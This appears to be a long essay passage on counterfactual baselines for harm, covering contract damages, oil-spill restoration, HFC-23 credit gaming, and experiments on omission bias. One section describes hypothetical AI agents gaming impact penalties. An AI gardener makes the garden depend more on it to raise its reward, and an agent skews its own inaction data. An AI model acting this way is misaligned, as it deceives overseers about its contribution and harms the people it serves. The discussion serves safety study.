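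In contract law, the wrongdoer has usually promised to improve something, so the state before the contract can be very different from the promised one. The standard example is *Hawkins v. McGee*, which the Supreme Court of New Hampshire decided in 1929. A surgeon, Edward McGee, guaranteed George Hawkins a perfect hand and grafted skin from Hawkins's chest onto his badly scarred palm. The operation made the hand worse, and the new skin grew hair.

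Suppose Hawkins's hand was worth 60 before the operation and 30 after it, and a perfect hand would be worth 100. He also paid a fee of 5 and suffered pain we can count as 10.

Lon Fuller and William Perdue named the possible measures in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936). Reliance damages put the victim back where he was before the promise. Hawkins would get 30 for the damage to his hand, 5 for the fee and 10 for the pain, or 45. Expectation damages put him where he would have been if the surgeon had kept the promise, so he would get 100 minus 30, or 70. A third measure, restitution, returns only what the surgeon gained, the fee of 5. "Restitution" has a different meaning in Article 35.

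The court chose expectation. It also held that the jury should not have considered the pain of the operation, because Hawkins had been willing to suffer that for a good hand. He would have suffered the pain and paid the fee even if the operation had succeeded, so neither adds to his loss. The trial judge had also let the jury consider the operation's ill effects, but these are already part of the difference between 100 and 30. If the jury added 30 for the worsening and 10 for the pain to the 70, Hawkins would get 110, more than the value of a perfect hand. The court ordered a new trial, and the parties settled.

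Fuller and Perdue found the expectation measure puzzling because it compensates people for something they never had. One of their explanations is that losses from reliance are hard to prove. Hawkins might have gone to another surgeon who would have brought the hand to 80. If so, he lost 50 by trusting McGee, not 30, but he would struggle to prove it. When other people would have made much the same promise, the expectation measure is a fair estimate of what the victim gave up by relying on the one he received.

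The measures also encourage different behaviour. Suppose a buyer has ordered a machine worth 100 to her, will pay 60 on delivery, and has spent 10 preparing for it. She ends up 30 ahead if the machine arrives and 10 behind if it doesn't. The seller would gain 25 by breaking the contract.

- If he owes reliance damages of 10, he breaks it and keeps 15. The buyer loses the 30 she would have gained, so together they are 15 worse off.
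- If he owes expectation damages of 40, he delivers. He would break the contract only if he gained more by it than she lost.

Expectation damages give the seller the right incentive, but they lead the buyer to ignore the risk of non-delivery. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980). Suppose the buyer could spend another 10 on preparations that would make the machine worth 12 more to her, and there is a 30% chance that the seller won't deliver. The preparations are worth only 8.4 on average, which is less than they cost. But with expectation damages she gets the 12 whether or not the machine arrives, so she makes them anyway. Reliance damages have the same problem, because they refund whatever she spends.

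People who face expectation damages may also promise less. In *Sullivan v. O'Connor* (1973), a plastic surgeon had promised to improve an entertainer's nose but disfigured it. The Massachusetts court worried that large awards would push doctors into defensive medicine. It thought expectation damages could be too harsh and the return of the fee too little, and it looked favourably on a reliance measure. That seems a reasonable compromise for a promise about a human body, which no surgeon can fully control.

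### Keeping the unreal history under control

Both the Chorzów measure and expectation damages depend on events that never took place, and courts have several ways to keep claimants from inventing them. The most basic is the burden of proof, which usually requires the claimant to show that the loss is more likely than not. Article 36 covers loss of profits only "insofar as it is established". After Guinea unlawfully arrested the tanker *Saiga*, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose flag the ship flew, included lost ship-registration fees in its claim. The tribunal rejected this part of the claim for lack of evidence, ILSA reports.

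Under a more-likely-than-not rule, an owner recovers either all of a possible gain or none of it. If a seized plant had a 60% chance of winning a contract worth 50, its owner recovers 50, but if the chance was 40%, the owner recovers nothing. Courts sometimes award the value of the chance instead, which would be 30 in the first case and 20 in the second. Torres cites work that finds investment tribunals increasingly ready to do so. This method is more accurate over many cases, although it gives almost every individual claimant the wrong amount.

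When a claimant can't prove what would have happened, a court may use a simpler baseline. In *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951), an Australian government body sold salvagers the wreck of an oil tanker that didn't exist. Nobody could estimate the profit they would have made from it, so the High Court of Australia awarded them the price they had paid and the cost of their search.

Sometimes evidence is missing because of the wrongdoer. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stone and wouldn't return it. The judge told the jury to assume the finest stone that would fit the setting unless the goldsmith produced the real one. This was deliberately unfair to the goldsmith, but otherwise he would have profited by hiding the stone. International judges have been more cautious about missing evidence.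 Álvarez-Zarate notes that, in its 2022 judgment on Congo's claims against Uganda, the International Court of Justice allowed for equitable considerations where the extent of the damage was uncertain.

The doctrine of remoteness limits how far a court follows the hypothetical history. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The owners would have earned more if the carrier had been on time, but they couldn't recover their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill had no spare shaft. The rule gives people with unusual risks a reason to mention them beforehand, when the carrier can still take more care or charge a higher price.

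Mitigation changes the other side of the comparison, the history in which the wrong occurred. Suppose the owner of the seized plant could have rented a replacement at a net cost of 4 a year, but stayed idle and lost 6 a year. A court will usually award only 4 a year, because it compares the history without the wrong to one in which the victim responded sensibly. Both histories are then hypothetical, and the court has to decide how much effort it can reasonably expect from someone who has just lost a factory.

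## Oil spills and the duty to restore nature

When an oil spill kills a marsh, fish and birds go without it until it grows back. The owner of a factory seized by a state can claim lost profits and perhaps rent a replacement, but nobody can rent a replacement marsh. Even without the spill, the marsh would have changed over those years through storms, erosion and a rising sea. Environmental law therefore needs a baseline that can change over time and a way to make up for what is lost until nature recovers.

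### Two definitions of the baseline

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, officials called trustees claim damages on the public's behalf for harm to nature. They represent the federal government, states and Indian tribes. The act's regulations (eCFR, *Definitions*) define the baseline as the condition of natural resources and services that "would have existed had the incident not occurred". Services are what a resource does for people or other resources, as when a marsh feeds shrimp or slows erosion.

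The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, has a very similar test. It measures damage against what "would have existed had the environmental damage not occurred", estimated from the best information available. It doesn't cover spills that fall under the international conventions on oil pollution from ships, so it mostly applies to other kinds of accident.

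Both laws compare the coast after the spill with the coast as it would have been without the spill but with everything else unchanged, including the operator's lawful business, such as drilling. In practice this is an expected-conduct baseline, because people expect an oil company to drill without spilling.

The two definitions differ in how clearly they let the baseline change over time. *Baseline* (2003), a presentation for a US assessment team, explains that the baseline is the condition the resource would be in today had the release not happened, which may differ from its condition before the release. The European definition refers to the condition "at the time of the damage". On the day of a spill, a marsh without the spill would be as it was the day before, so a literal reading comes close to a starting-state baseline. But the directive also requires compensation for services that the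 damaged resource can't provide, and a marsh that was sinking anyway would have provided fewer of them. An operator could therefore argue that the baseline should decline as the marsh would have done without the spill.

Nature also varies from year to year without any trend. The directive lets authorities disregard losses smaller than the normal fluctuations of a species or habitat. If between 80 and 120 pairs of birds usually nest in a marsh, a fall from 110 to 95 might not count, even if the oil caused all of it. This avoids arguments over differences that can't be reliably detected, but it also excuses small losses that are real. *Regulatory Requirements to Consider Baseline in NRDA* (2022), a presentation on industry's experience, lists recurring disputes over whether to use a single figure or a range, which area to use for comparison, and how to treat older damage.

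For contaminated land, the directive requires the operator only to remove any significant risk to human health, given the land's current or approved use, not to return the land to its baseline. A site approved for a car park may therefore need less cleaning than one approved for a playground.

### Estimating a Gulf without the spill

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 released 3.19 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over nearly three months. Surveyors found oil on more than 1,300 miles of shoreline. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *Injury to Natural Resources* describes an assessment that took roughly 20,000 field trips and produced over 100,000 samples.

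The trustees first had to establish that the spill caused an injury. They looked for a route by which the oil could have reached a resource, evidence that it did, and harm that resulted. They then measured the injury against the baseline. They couldn't observe what the Gulf would have been like without the spill, so they combined several kinds of evidence.

The simplest baseline was data from before the oil arrived. Scientists sampled the seabed in seagrass beds around Louisiana's Chandeleur Islands between May and July 2010, before oil reached them, and again in August and September. Concentrations of a group of toxic oil compounds were 8 to 12 times higher on average in the later samples. A starting-state baseline works well here because little else was likely to raise the concentrations that much in a few months.

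The older measurements weren't sufficient for marsh soils, so the trustees used samples taken after the spill. They chose samples that didn't chemically match the spilled oil and came from at least 100 metres away from any sign of it. The average background level was 26 parts per billion in salt marshes behind Louisiana's barrier islands and 4,278 in the reed marshes of the Mississippi Delta. A reading of 1,000 would therefore suggest serious pollution in the salt marshes but unusually clean soil in the reed marshes.

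To measure damage to plants, the trustees relied on reference sites, which are similar places that the oil didn't reach. They returned to about 200 sites over four years and grouped them by how much of the plants' stems the oil had covered. These were the results for salt marshes on the Louisiana mainland in 2010, compared with unoiled sites:

| Share of stem covered in oil | Loss of living plant matter above ground | Expected recovery time |
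|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 26% | 2 years |
| 10–50% | 11% | 2 years |
| 50–90% | 53% | 8 years |
| 90–100% | 39% | 8 years |

The damage extended along 350 to 721 miles of shoreline, depending on the statistical method. The losses don't rise steadily with the amount of oil, so the individual percentages probably reflect some other differences between the sites. The trustees found no significant differences in soil, elevation, flooding or exposure to waves. Oil is still the best explanation for the overall loss.

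Reference sites have an important advantage over old data because they go through the same storms and sea-level rise as the damaged sites, so the baseline reflects these changes without anyone having to forecast them. But they work only if they are free of oil. Surveyors later found oil on plants in some places where earlier surveyors had seen none, and the trustees excluded these places from the comparison. Including them would have made the baseline too low and the damage look smaller.

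Erosion also washed away part or all of many study sites, which left fewer to compare. By the fourth year the trustees found fewer significant differences between oiled and unoiled marshes, but they warned against treating this as proof of full recovery.

One can also count dead animals, which requires no estimate of the whole population. The trustees gave these counts little weight because so many animals died where nobody could see them. For fish, they used models that combined the oil's concentration in the water with its toxicity.

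They also counted harm from the cleanup. Officials in Louisiana opened river gates to push the oil away from the coast, and the fresh water harmed oysters, shrimp and underwater plants. It may also have kept oil out of some marshes. A comparison with a Gulf without the spill correctly counts the oysters the fresh water killed as harm, and doesn't count any marsh it saved. This gives the people directing a cleanup a reason to choose the response that does the least damage overall.

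The company that caused a spill can take part in this process, and BP's representatives joined the teams that surveyed the shoreline. But the trustees decide what the baseline is. If they follow the regulations, courts presume their assessment is correct unless the company shows otherwise, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2013) explains.

The Deepwater Horizon trustees measured injuries where this would help them plan restoration, and found so many connected injuries that they chose a plan for the ecosystem as a whole, according to their *Introduction and Executive Summary*. The final sum for natural resource damages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Gulf Coast Restoration* puts at $8.8 billion, didn't come from adding up every loss.

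### Making up for the lost years

The US regulations divide the repair into two parts. Primary restoration returns the resource to its baseline, which may mean replanting a marsh or just letting it recover. Compensatory restoration makes up for interim losses, the services lost between the incident and recovery. The European directive adds complementary remediation for resources that never fully recover, such as creating a similar habitat elsewhere. Under the directive, compensation for interim losses consists of further improvements to nature, not payments to members of the public. The aim resembles the full reparation of the Chorzów judgment, but the compensation is new habitat instead of money.

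Assessors often use habitat equivalency analysis to decide how much habitat to restore. It measures losses and gains in acre-years, where one acre-year is all the services that one acre of healthy habitat provides in a year. Suppose oil damages 100 acres of marsh, which then provide 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their original services over the next five years. The marsh may have been stable before the spill, or it may already have been losing 5 percentage points a year.

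| Year | Actual services | Loss from the pre-spill state | Services expected without the spill | Loss from the declining baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 95 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 85 | 5 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | | 150 | | 110 |

The public lost 150 acre-years compared with the pre-spill state, but 110 compared with what would have happened anyway. The spill didn't cause the other 40 acre-years of loss, which are like the diner's meal in the Sushi test. If the marsh had been improving by 5 points a year instead, the loss would be 200 acre-years, and the marsh would still be far below its baseline in the fifth year.

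In the fifth year, the marsh provides 10 acre-years more than it would have without the spill, perhaps because the operator planted sturdier grass. The table counts this gain as zero. Subtracting it would reduce the total to 100, which seems fair if the operator paid for the improvement, but the gain doesn't help the animals that went without the marsh in the first year. Under the US definition, interim losses end once the resource has returned to its baseline, which supports counting the gain as zero.

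Assessors also discount these figures, usually by 3% a year, so services count for less the later they arrive. *Habitat Equivalency Analysis*, by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, notes that an operator who delays restoration must therefore restore more acres.

Suppose each acre of new marsh provides full services for 20 years, starting in year 6. Discounted back to year 1, those services total about 13.2 acre-years. The operator then owes 8.1 acres under the declining baseline and 10.9 under the pre-spill one. Starting the new marsh ten years later also raises the 8.1 acres to 10.9, so in this example the delay adds as many acres as using the pre-spill baseline.

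One advantage of this method is that nobody has to put a price on a marsh. But Integral Economics (2025), a consultancy, points out that the discount rate still assigns relative values to services in different years. The method also assumes that an acre of new marsh provides the same services as an acre of the old one.

The new marsh needs a baseline as well. If the land would have turned into marsh without the project, the project adds nothing. If the old and new marshes face the same conditions, the forecast for the old one should also apply to the new one, and an operator who says the old marsh was sinking should have to explain why the new one won't. If the new marsh also loses 5 points a year, each acre provides only 10.5 acre-years over 20 years instead of 20. Before discounting, the operator would need 10.5 acres instead of 5.5 to make up for 110 acre-years.

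### A refinery that lowers its own baseline

An operator facing a claim benefits from a low baseline, and may have helped to lower it. *Baseline* explains that permitted events can make the baseline differ from the condition before a release. The European directive likewise excludes harm to species and habitats if the authorities identified that harm beforehand and expressly authorized it. Suppose a refinery's permitted discharges have cut a marsh's services from 100 to 70, and a spill then cuts them to 40. The refinery owes for the 30 lost in the spill, although its discharges and the spill together removed 60.

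This is reasonable if the authorities considered the marsh when they granted the permit. It also gives the refinery a reason to care less about the marsh, because each acre it lawfully degrades reduces what it would owe for a future spill. That incentive is probably weak, since few companies plan to have a spill. It is much stronger when a company earns money every day from the gap between its conduct and its baseline.

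### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories could earn credits by cutting their emissions below a baseline. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another gas. Countries and companies with emission limits could buy credits and emit more. A credit for a reduction that didn't happen could therefore raise total emissions.

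Some of the largest projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The treaty's accounting counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The environmental campaign group EIA (2010) reported that destroying the gas cost about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits could sell for up to 70 times as much.

Without the scheme, factories would normally have released the gas, so the baseline was roughly the amount they produced. If a factory made $Q$ tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste ratio of $w$, and destroyed all of its HFC-23, it could earn

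$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700 \times w \times Q$$

The factory controlled both $w$ and $Q$. If it made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste ratio of 1.1%, it earned about 1.3 million credits. If it ran the process less carefully and let the ratio rise to 3%, it earned about 3.5 million. At €10 a credit, the extra waste brought in €22 million and cost about €0.4 million to destroy.

The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for projects in developing countries, had rules against this. They capped each factory's credited waste ratio at 3% or the factory's lowest annual ratio in a three-year period between 2000 and 2004, whichever was lower. Factories without such data received a default of 1.5%. A second cap, based on past production, limited how much HCFC-22 could count.

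These caps removed the reward for exceeding past levels but kept the reward for matching them. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined the scheme's 19 registered projects and found that most factories kept their waste ratio at or just above the credited maximum. Before the scheme, their ratios had varied much more.

The best evidence came from two factories that reached their annual production cap early. For the rest of the year they couldn't earn credits, whatever their waste ratio. Both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 in those periods, and one reached a ratio of 1.1%. Another factory cut back or stopped production after reaching its cap and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* also found significantly less HFC-23 in periods without credits.

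These periods are unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the scheme, because the same factories were running without the reward. There were too few such periods to show exactly how much every factory inflated its waste, but it is hard to explain innocently why so many factories would stay just above their individual limits.

### Removing the caps in Russia

A separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, covered countries that had their own emission targets. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects that destroyed HFC-23 and SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, at two Russian sites. Two of the projects at first used the Clean Development Mechanism's safeguards but dropped them in June 2011, retroactively to January 2010.

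Waste production rose to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011, mostly because the factories produced more waste per unit of their main product. Their output of the main product changed little. A third project, which never had safeguards, also produced more waste than in the past. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits they earned for periods without safeguards.

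The timing makes this strong evidence. The same rise appeared at all four factories when their operators could first profit from it, and it lasted. Ordinary changes in demand would have affected the factories' output more than their wastefulness.

Outside auditors didn't prevent the problem. The original project documents stated that the two sites had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the projects began, and one auditing firm confirmed this. The revised documents stated that the sites had destroyed none, which raises the baseline, and a different firm confirmed that version.

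Joint Implementation had a further protection, which also failed. For every credit, the host country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances, so excess credits should have forced it to cut emissions elsewhere. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed and could cancel them without cutting emissions.

### Changing the rules

Carbon Market Watch asked the Clean Development Mechanism to credit a waste ratio of no more than 1%, because one factory had come close to that when it had nothing to gain from waste. EIA reported that the scheme's own experts confirmed the existing rules could overestimate the baseline, and that the scheme revised the limit in November 2011. The European Union also adopted a regulation banning HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in June 2011, the same month the Russian projects dropped their safeguards.

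A later study by the research institute RFF was less critical of the original caps. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, the study found that some factories had raised HCFC-22 production during the years that set their baselines, and so received too many credits. Other factories received too few, so the scheme may have credited about the right total. Even so, each factory still had an incentive to raise its own baseline. This is a weakness of baselines based on past conduct, since a company that expects the rule can change its conduct early to get a more favorable baseline.

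*Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production* notes that since January 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required producers to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production as far as practicable. Producers that have to destroy the gas anyway have no reason to make more of it.

### An agent that feeds its own baseline

If an agent's conduct affects its baseline, and a worse baseline benefits the agent, it has a reason to make the baseline worse. The robot that disabled its own steering gave up some of its later choices to lower its penalty. An agent can also lower its penalty by making the baseline worse, and it keeps all its choices when it does so.

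Suppose the AI gardener's reward is the garden's value minus what it would be worth if the AI stopped work today. The garden is worth 90 and would fall to 60 without the AI, so the reward is 30. The AI then replaces the hardy plants with ones that look just as good but need more water. The garden is still worth 90 but would now fall to 40 without the AI. The reward rises to 50, although the owner has gained nothing and now depends more heavily on the AI.

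This trick fails under the inaction baseline, which is a history where the AI did nothing from the start and so never replaced the plants. The stepwise inaction baseline includes the thirsty plants in its starting point, so the trick still works. A baseline that uses the AI's past performance has a similar weakness, since the AI could work badly while the owner is setting the standard and then take credit for improving.

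An agent can skew even the inaction baseline if it supplies the data for it. Krakovna and colleagues' agents estimated the effects of inaction from what happened when the agents did nothing. An AI gardener that rested only on the hottest days would collect evidence that untended gardens die quickly, and would then seem to do more good than it does. It is safer to take the estimate from gardens the AI doesn't control, as the trustees did with unoiled marshes.

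A designer could also observe the agent when nothing depends on the result, as happened by accident with the two factories. But the factories' operators didn't know that anyone would use those months to argue for a lower limit. If they had known, they would have had good reason to keep the waste ratio high even while they couldn't earn credits.

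## Experiments on what people compare harm with

The owner of a garden just looks at it and feels well or badly treated, without arguing about a baseline as a factory owner can with auditors. Many experiments in psychology and economics bear on which comparison people make in such cases. Most had participants judge whether an act was fair, wrong, blameworthy or advisable, and few had them judge how much harm it did. This matters because people can agree that someone lost out and still think nobody did anything wrong.

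### Yesterday's price and last month's wage

For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge how businesses behaved in short stories. In one story, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82% called this unfair.

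In another story, a photocopying shop paid its one employee $9 an hour. A nearby factory closed, and similar shops started hiring reliable workers at $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83% of 98 people called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, only 27% of a separate group of 125 called it unfair. People seem to have compared the current worker's pay with that worker's earlier pay, and the replacement's pay with the going rate. A change in the kind of work can have a similar effect even if the workers stay. When a house painter moved into landscaping, where wages were lower, and cut his two assistants' pay from $9 to $7, 37% called it unfair.

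Kahneman and colleagues use the term "reference transaction" for the precedent that people compare against. They stress that people use it because it is normal, not because it is just.

In the shovel and wage stories, the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same answer, because a store that does nothing goes on charging $15 and an owner who does nothing goes on paying $9. Two other stories partly separate the baselines. In the first, there is no inflation and a company cuts pay by 7%, which 62% of people called unfair. In the second, inflation is 12% and the company raises pay by only 5%, which 22% called unfair. The workers' purchasing power falls by 7% in the first story and about 6% in the second, so the loss is almost the same under a starting-state baseline based on purchasing power. But the workers in the second story would have been even worse off if the company had left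 pay alone, so people's answers fit an inaction baseline. They fit a starting-state baseline equally well if people were counting dollars and ignoring what the dollars could buy, which is how the researchers explain them.

The starting state doesn't explain every answer, even when the harm is measured in dollars. When a car dealer raised the price of a scarce model from the list price to $200 above it, 71% of people called it unfair. When a dealer who had been selling at $200 below the list price went back to the list price, 42% did. Both increases were $200, but some people apparently saw the list price as normal and the second dealer's discount as a bonus. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, also treat people's past experience of a market as a reference point for fairness.

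These surveys are weaker evidence about harm than about fairness. In one story, a landlord whose costs have risen raises the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, who will have to move. The tenant is worse off, yet 75% of respondents found the increase acceptable. They allowed a business to protect its usual profit at someone else's expense, which affects whether the loss is fair but doesn't make it smaller.

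### The vaccine that kills fewer children than the flu

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a case in which doing nothing is dangerous. In their experiment, published in 1990 and described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate they would accept from the vaccine.

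A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate below 10. Most people's limit was well below 9, and the average among these reluctant participants was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.

The harm-averse formula from Richens and colleagues produces much the same behaviour. If the default is no vaccine, nearly every child the vaccine kills counts as harmed, because that child would probably have survived the epidemic. If the vaccine kills $v$ children in 10,000 and harm has an extra weight of $\lambda$, the parent should vaccinate when

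$$(1+\lambda)\,v < 10$$

A limit of 5 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1. The formula also implies that the reluctance should disappear if the vaccine kills only children who would have died of the flu anyway, since it then harms nobody. Participants became much less reluctant when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill only such children. This suggests that people care what would have happened to the same child, as the counterfactual comparative account says they should. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011) likewise found that whether a harm was inevitable independently affects moral judgments.

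Other results don't fit the formula. No finite $\lambda$ would make someone refuse a vaccine with a tiny risk. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron also report that people become more reluctant if they hear that the deaths occur in a particular "risk group". The overall risk is the same and no test can show who belongs to the group, so the expected harm to the child hasn't changed and harm aversion gives no reason for the extra reluctance.

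Omission bias may affect real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist the vaccine, but a correlation can't show whether the bias caused the resistance.

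### Judging other people's omissions

In a story from a 1991 paper, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, he recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, he is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he made the recommendation, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. In *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman successfully replicated an experiment from the same paper with 313 people.

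In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) tested whether the effect extends beyond violence. They gave 151 students 12 pairs of stories about offences such as theft, cheating, littering and causing an injury. In each pair, one person committed the offence by acting and the other by letting it happen. The students rated the omission as less wrong for 11 of the 12 offences. For the other offence, marijuana use, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

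The order of the stories affected the results. Students who judged the omissions first rated them as less wrong than the acts for all 12 offences. Among students who judged the acts first, the difference disappeared for four offences, including euthanasia and littering. Perhaps someone who has just condemned an act notices that the omission leads to the same result. If so, the effect depends partly on what a person has already thought about.

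*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) controlled the outcomes more closely. In two studies, each with 40 participants, people watched someone choose between earning more money and giving a stranger fewer electric shocks. One option was the default and took effect if the chooser did nothing. The same number of extra shocks sometimes resulted from switching and sometimes from leaving the default alone.

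Participants blamed people more for harmful choices and praised them more for helpful ones when those people had acted by switching. On a scale from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy), each effect was about 0.05 or 0.06. We would expect this pattern if people use the result of doing nothing as a reference point.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average omission effect of 0.45 standard deviations, but the plausible range was 0.14 to 0.77. There was also some sign that journals were more likely to publish positive results.

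### Separating the past from doing nothing

In most of these stories, doing nothing also keeps things as they were. Baron and Ritov separated inaction from keeping things the same in five experiments, which come close to directly testing the starting-state baseline against the inaction baseline. The experiments measured how advisable people thought a decision was, or how people would feel about it, but not how much harm it did.

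In one experiment, 62 students read about two investors who each earned 6,000 shekels when they could have earned 10,000. One had kept his old shares and the other had switched. About 68% of the students thought the investor who kept his shares would feel better. The percentage was the same when the investors lost money, so whether the investors ended up richer or poorer than they started didn't change how much worse the students expected switching to feel.

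In the last experiment, 89 people rated decisions about cholesterol medicine from −100 (bad) to 100 (good). The patient would stay on the current medicine if nobody did anything, but their cholesterol level was going to change even then. One option led to a level 30% above normal and the other to 40% above normal.

| Level before | Level after | Rating if someone switched the medicine | Rating if nobody did anything |
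|---|---|---|---|
| 50% above normal | 30% above normal | 72 | 68 |
| 50% above normal | 40% above normal | −14 | 1 |
| 20% above normal | 30% above normal | 27 | 27 |
| 20% above normal | 40% above normal | −61 | −54 |

The two baselines give opposite results for switching in the middle two rows. People rated switching −14 when it left a patient at 40% instead of the 50% they would have had if nobody had acted, even though the patient was better off than before. They rated it 27 when it left a patient at 30% instead of 20%, even though the patient was worse off than before. In both cases, the sign of the rating matches the inaction baseline.

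But the starting state strongly affected the size of the ratings. Switching to reach 30% instead of 40% was rated 72 for a patient who started at 50% and 27 for one who started at 20%, although the switch made the same difference to both. Changing the starting level moved the ratings by 41 to 55 points, while the ratings for acting and doing nothing never differed by more than 15.

A pure inaction baseline also scores every decision to do nothing as zero, but people rated leaving the medicine alone at −54 when a switch would have been better. The question may partly explain this, since anyone asked whether a decision was advisable will naturally consider the other option. Someone asked how much the patient had suffered might pay more attention to the starting level.

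People may also mention the past because they see it as evidence about what would happen if they did nothing, rather than as a baseline. In another experiment, Baron and Ritov told participants how many children had died of the flu the year before and how many unvaccinated children would die in the coming year. They varied last year's figure but kept the forecast at 10 in 10,000. Of 29 people, 16 were more willing to vaccinate when last year's figure was higher. Six of them explained that last year's deaths were evidence about next year's, despite the forecast.

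### When the omission effect disappears

In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) found no omission bias in a study of hypothetical cancer treatments. Some participants read that a treatment failed to relieve a painful symptom of the disease, while others read that the treatment caused the same pain as a side effect. The two groups rated the treatments as equally ethical to fund.

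The researchers suggest that omission bias might appear only when people can compare an act with an omission, and in this study each person saw just one kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jamison and colleagues found the effect when different people judged acts and omissions. The study is also limited evidence against the bias because only 126 of its 249 participants passed a comprehension check, and the rest were excluded. Every treatment saved lives, too, which may have made the source of the pain seem unimportant.

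In the first experiment of *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (Gärtner and Sandberg, 2017), 400 people in Copenhagen divided real money with a stranger. They chose between a selfish split, with 90 Danish kroner for themselves and 10 for the stranger, and an equal split of 70 each. When the selfish split was preselected on the screen, some participants had to press a button to confirm it, while others could let a timer run out. Among those who had to press the button, 44% chose the selfish split, compared with 47% of those who could do nothing, a difference well within chance.

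In the second experiment, with 453 people online, the selfish split was $1.05 and $0.05, and the fair split was $0.70 each. In two of the three groups, the instructions described the selfish split as the payments participants already had.

| What participants saw | Chose the selfish split |
|---|---|
| Two options, neither of them already in place | 33.8% |
| Selfish split already in place, and they had to confirm it | 57.6% |
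| Selfish split already in place, and they could keep it by doing nothing | 56.3% |

People behaved much more selfishly when the money seemed to be theirs already, but being able to keep it by doing nothing made no difference. A third experiment, with 448 people and half as much time to decide, again found no effect of being able to keep the money by doing nothing. The effect of seeming ownership was smaller this time, and the evidence for it was weaker.

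These results favour the starting state over inaction. If the stranger starts with 5 cents and ends with 5 cents, a person can tell themselves they took nothing. One explanation for the contrast with the tennis story is that people judging others use an omission as a clue to intent, but already know their own intentions. The 2022 meta-analysis fits this explanation, because it found stronger effects for morality and blame than for decisions.

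### What other drivers expected

Neither the past nor inaction is a good baseline when everyone expects constant activity. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna discussed this using the example of traffic. Krakovna had suggested that stepwise inaction was the natural way to measure an agent's impact on a person. Shah replied that this would compare other drivers with drivers who suddenly fall unconscious. The unconscious drivers would cause crashes and a huge traffic jam, so every driver who stays awake would count as having an enormous effect on you.

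Shah proposed comparing what the agent does with what the person expected it to do. By this measure, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls unconscious has a large one. When someone steps on your foot or steals your wallet, comparing with what you expected gives the same answer as comparing with inaction, because people don't usually expect either act.

Krakovna answered that an inaction baseline could start earlier, before the other drivers left their garages. Shah objected that a person's life, unlike a training episode, has no definite starting point for the comparison. Shah also noted that the roads would be empty in this baseline, so you would constantly be suffering the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

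Krakovna objected on more practical grounds that an expectation is also a counterfactual, that it requires a lot of information from the person, and that the person may not have a settled one. For example, someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also think they should have expected it. Shah agreed that his proposal would be hard to turn into code. He meant it to describe what people would call impact, and took no firm position on what to penalize in an AI.

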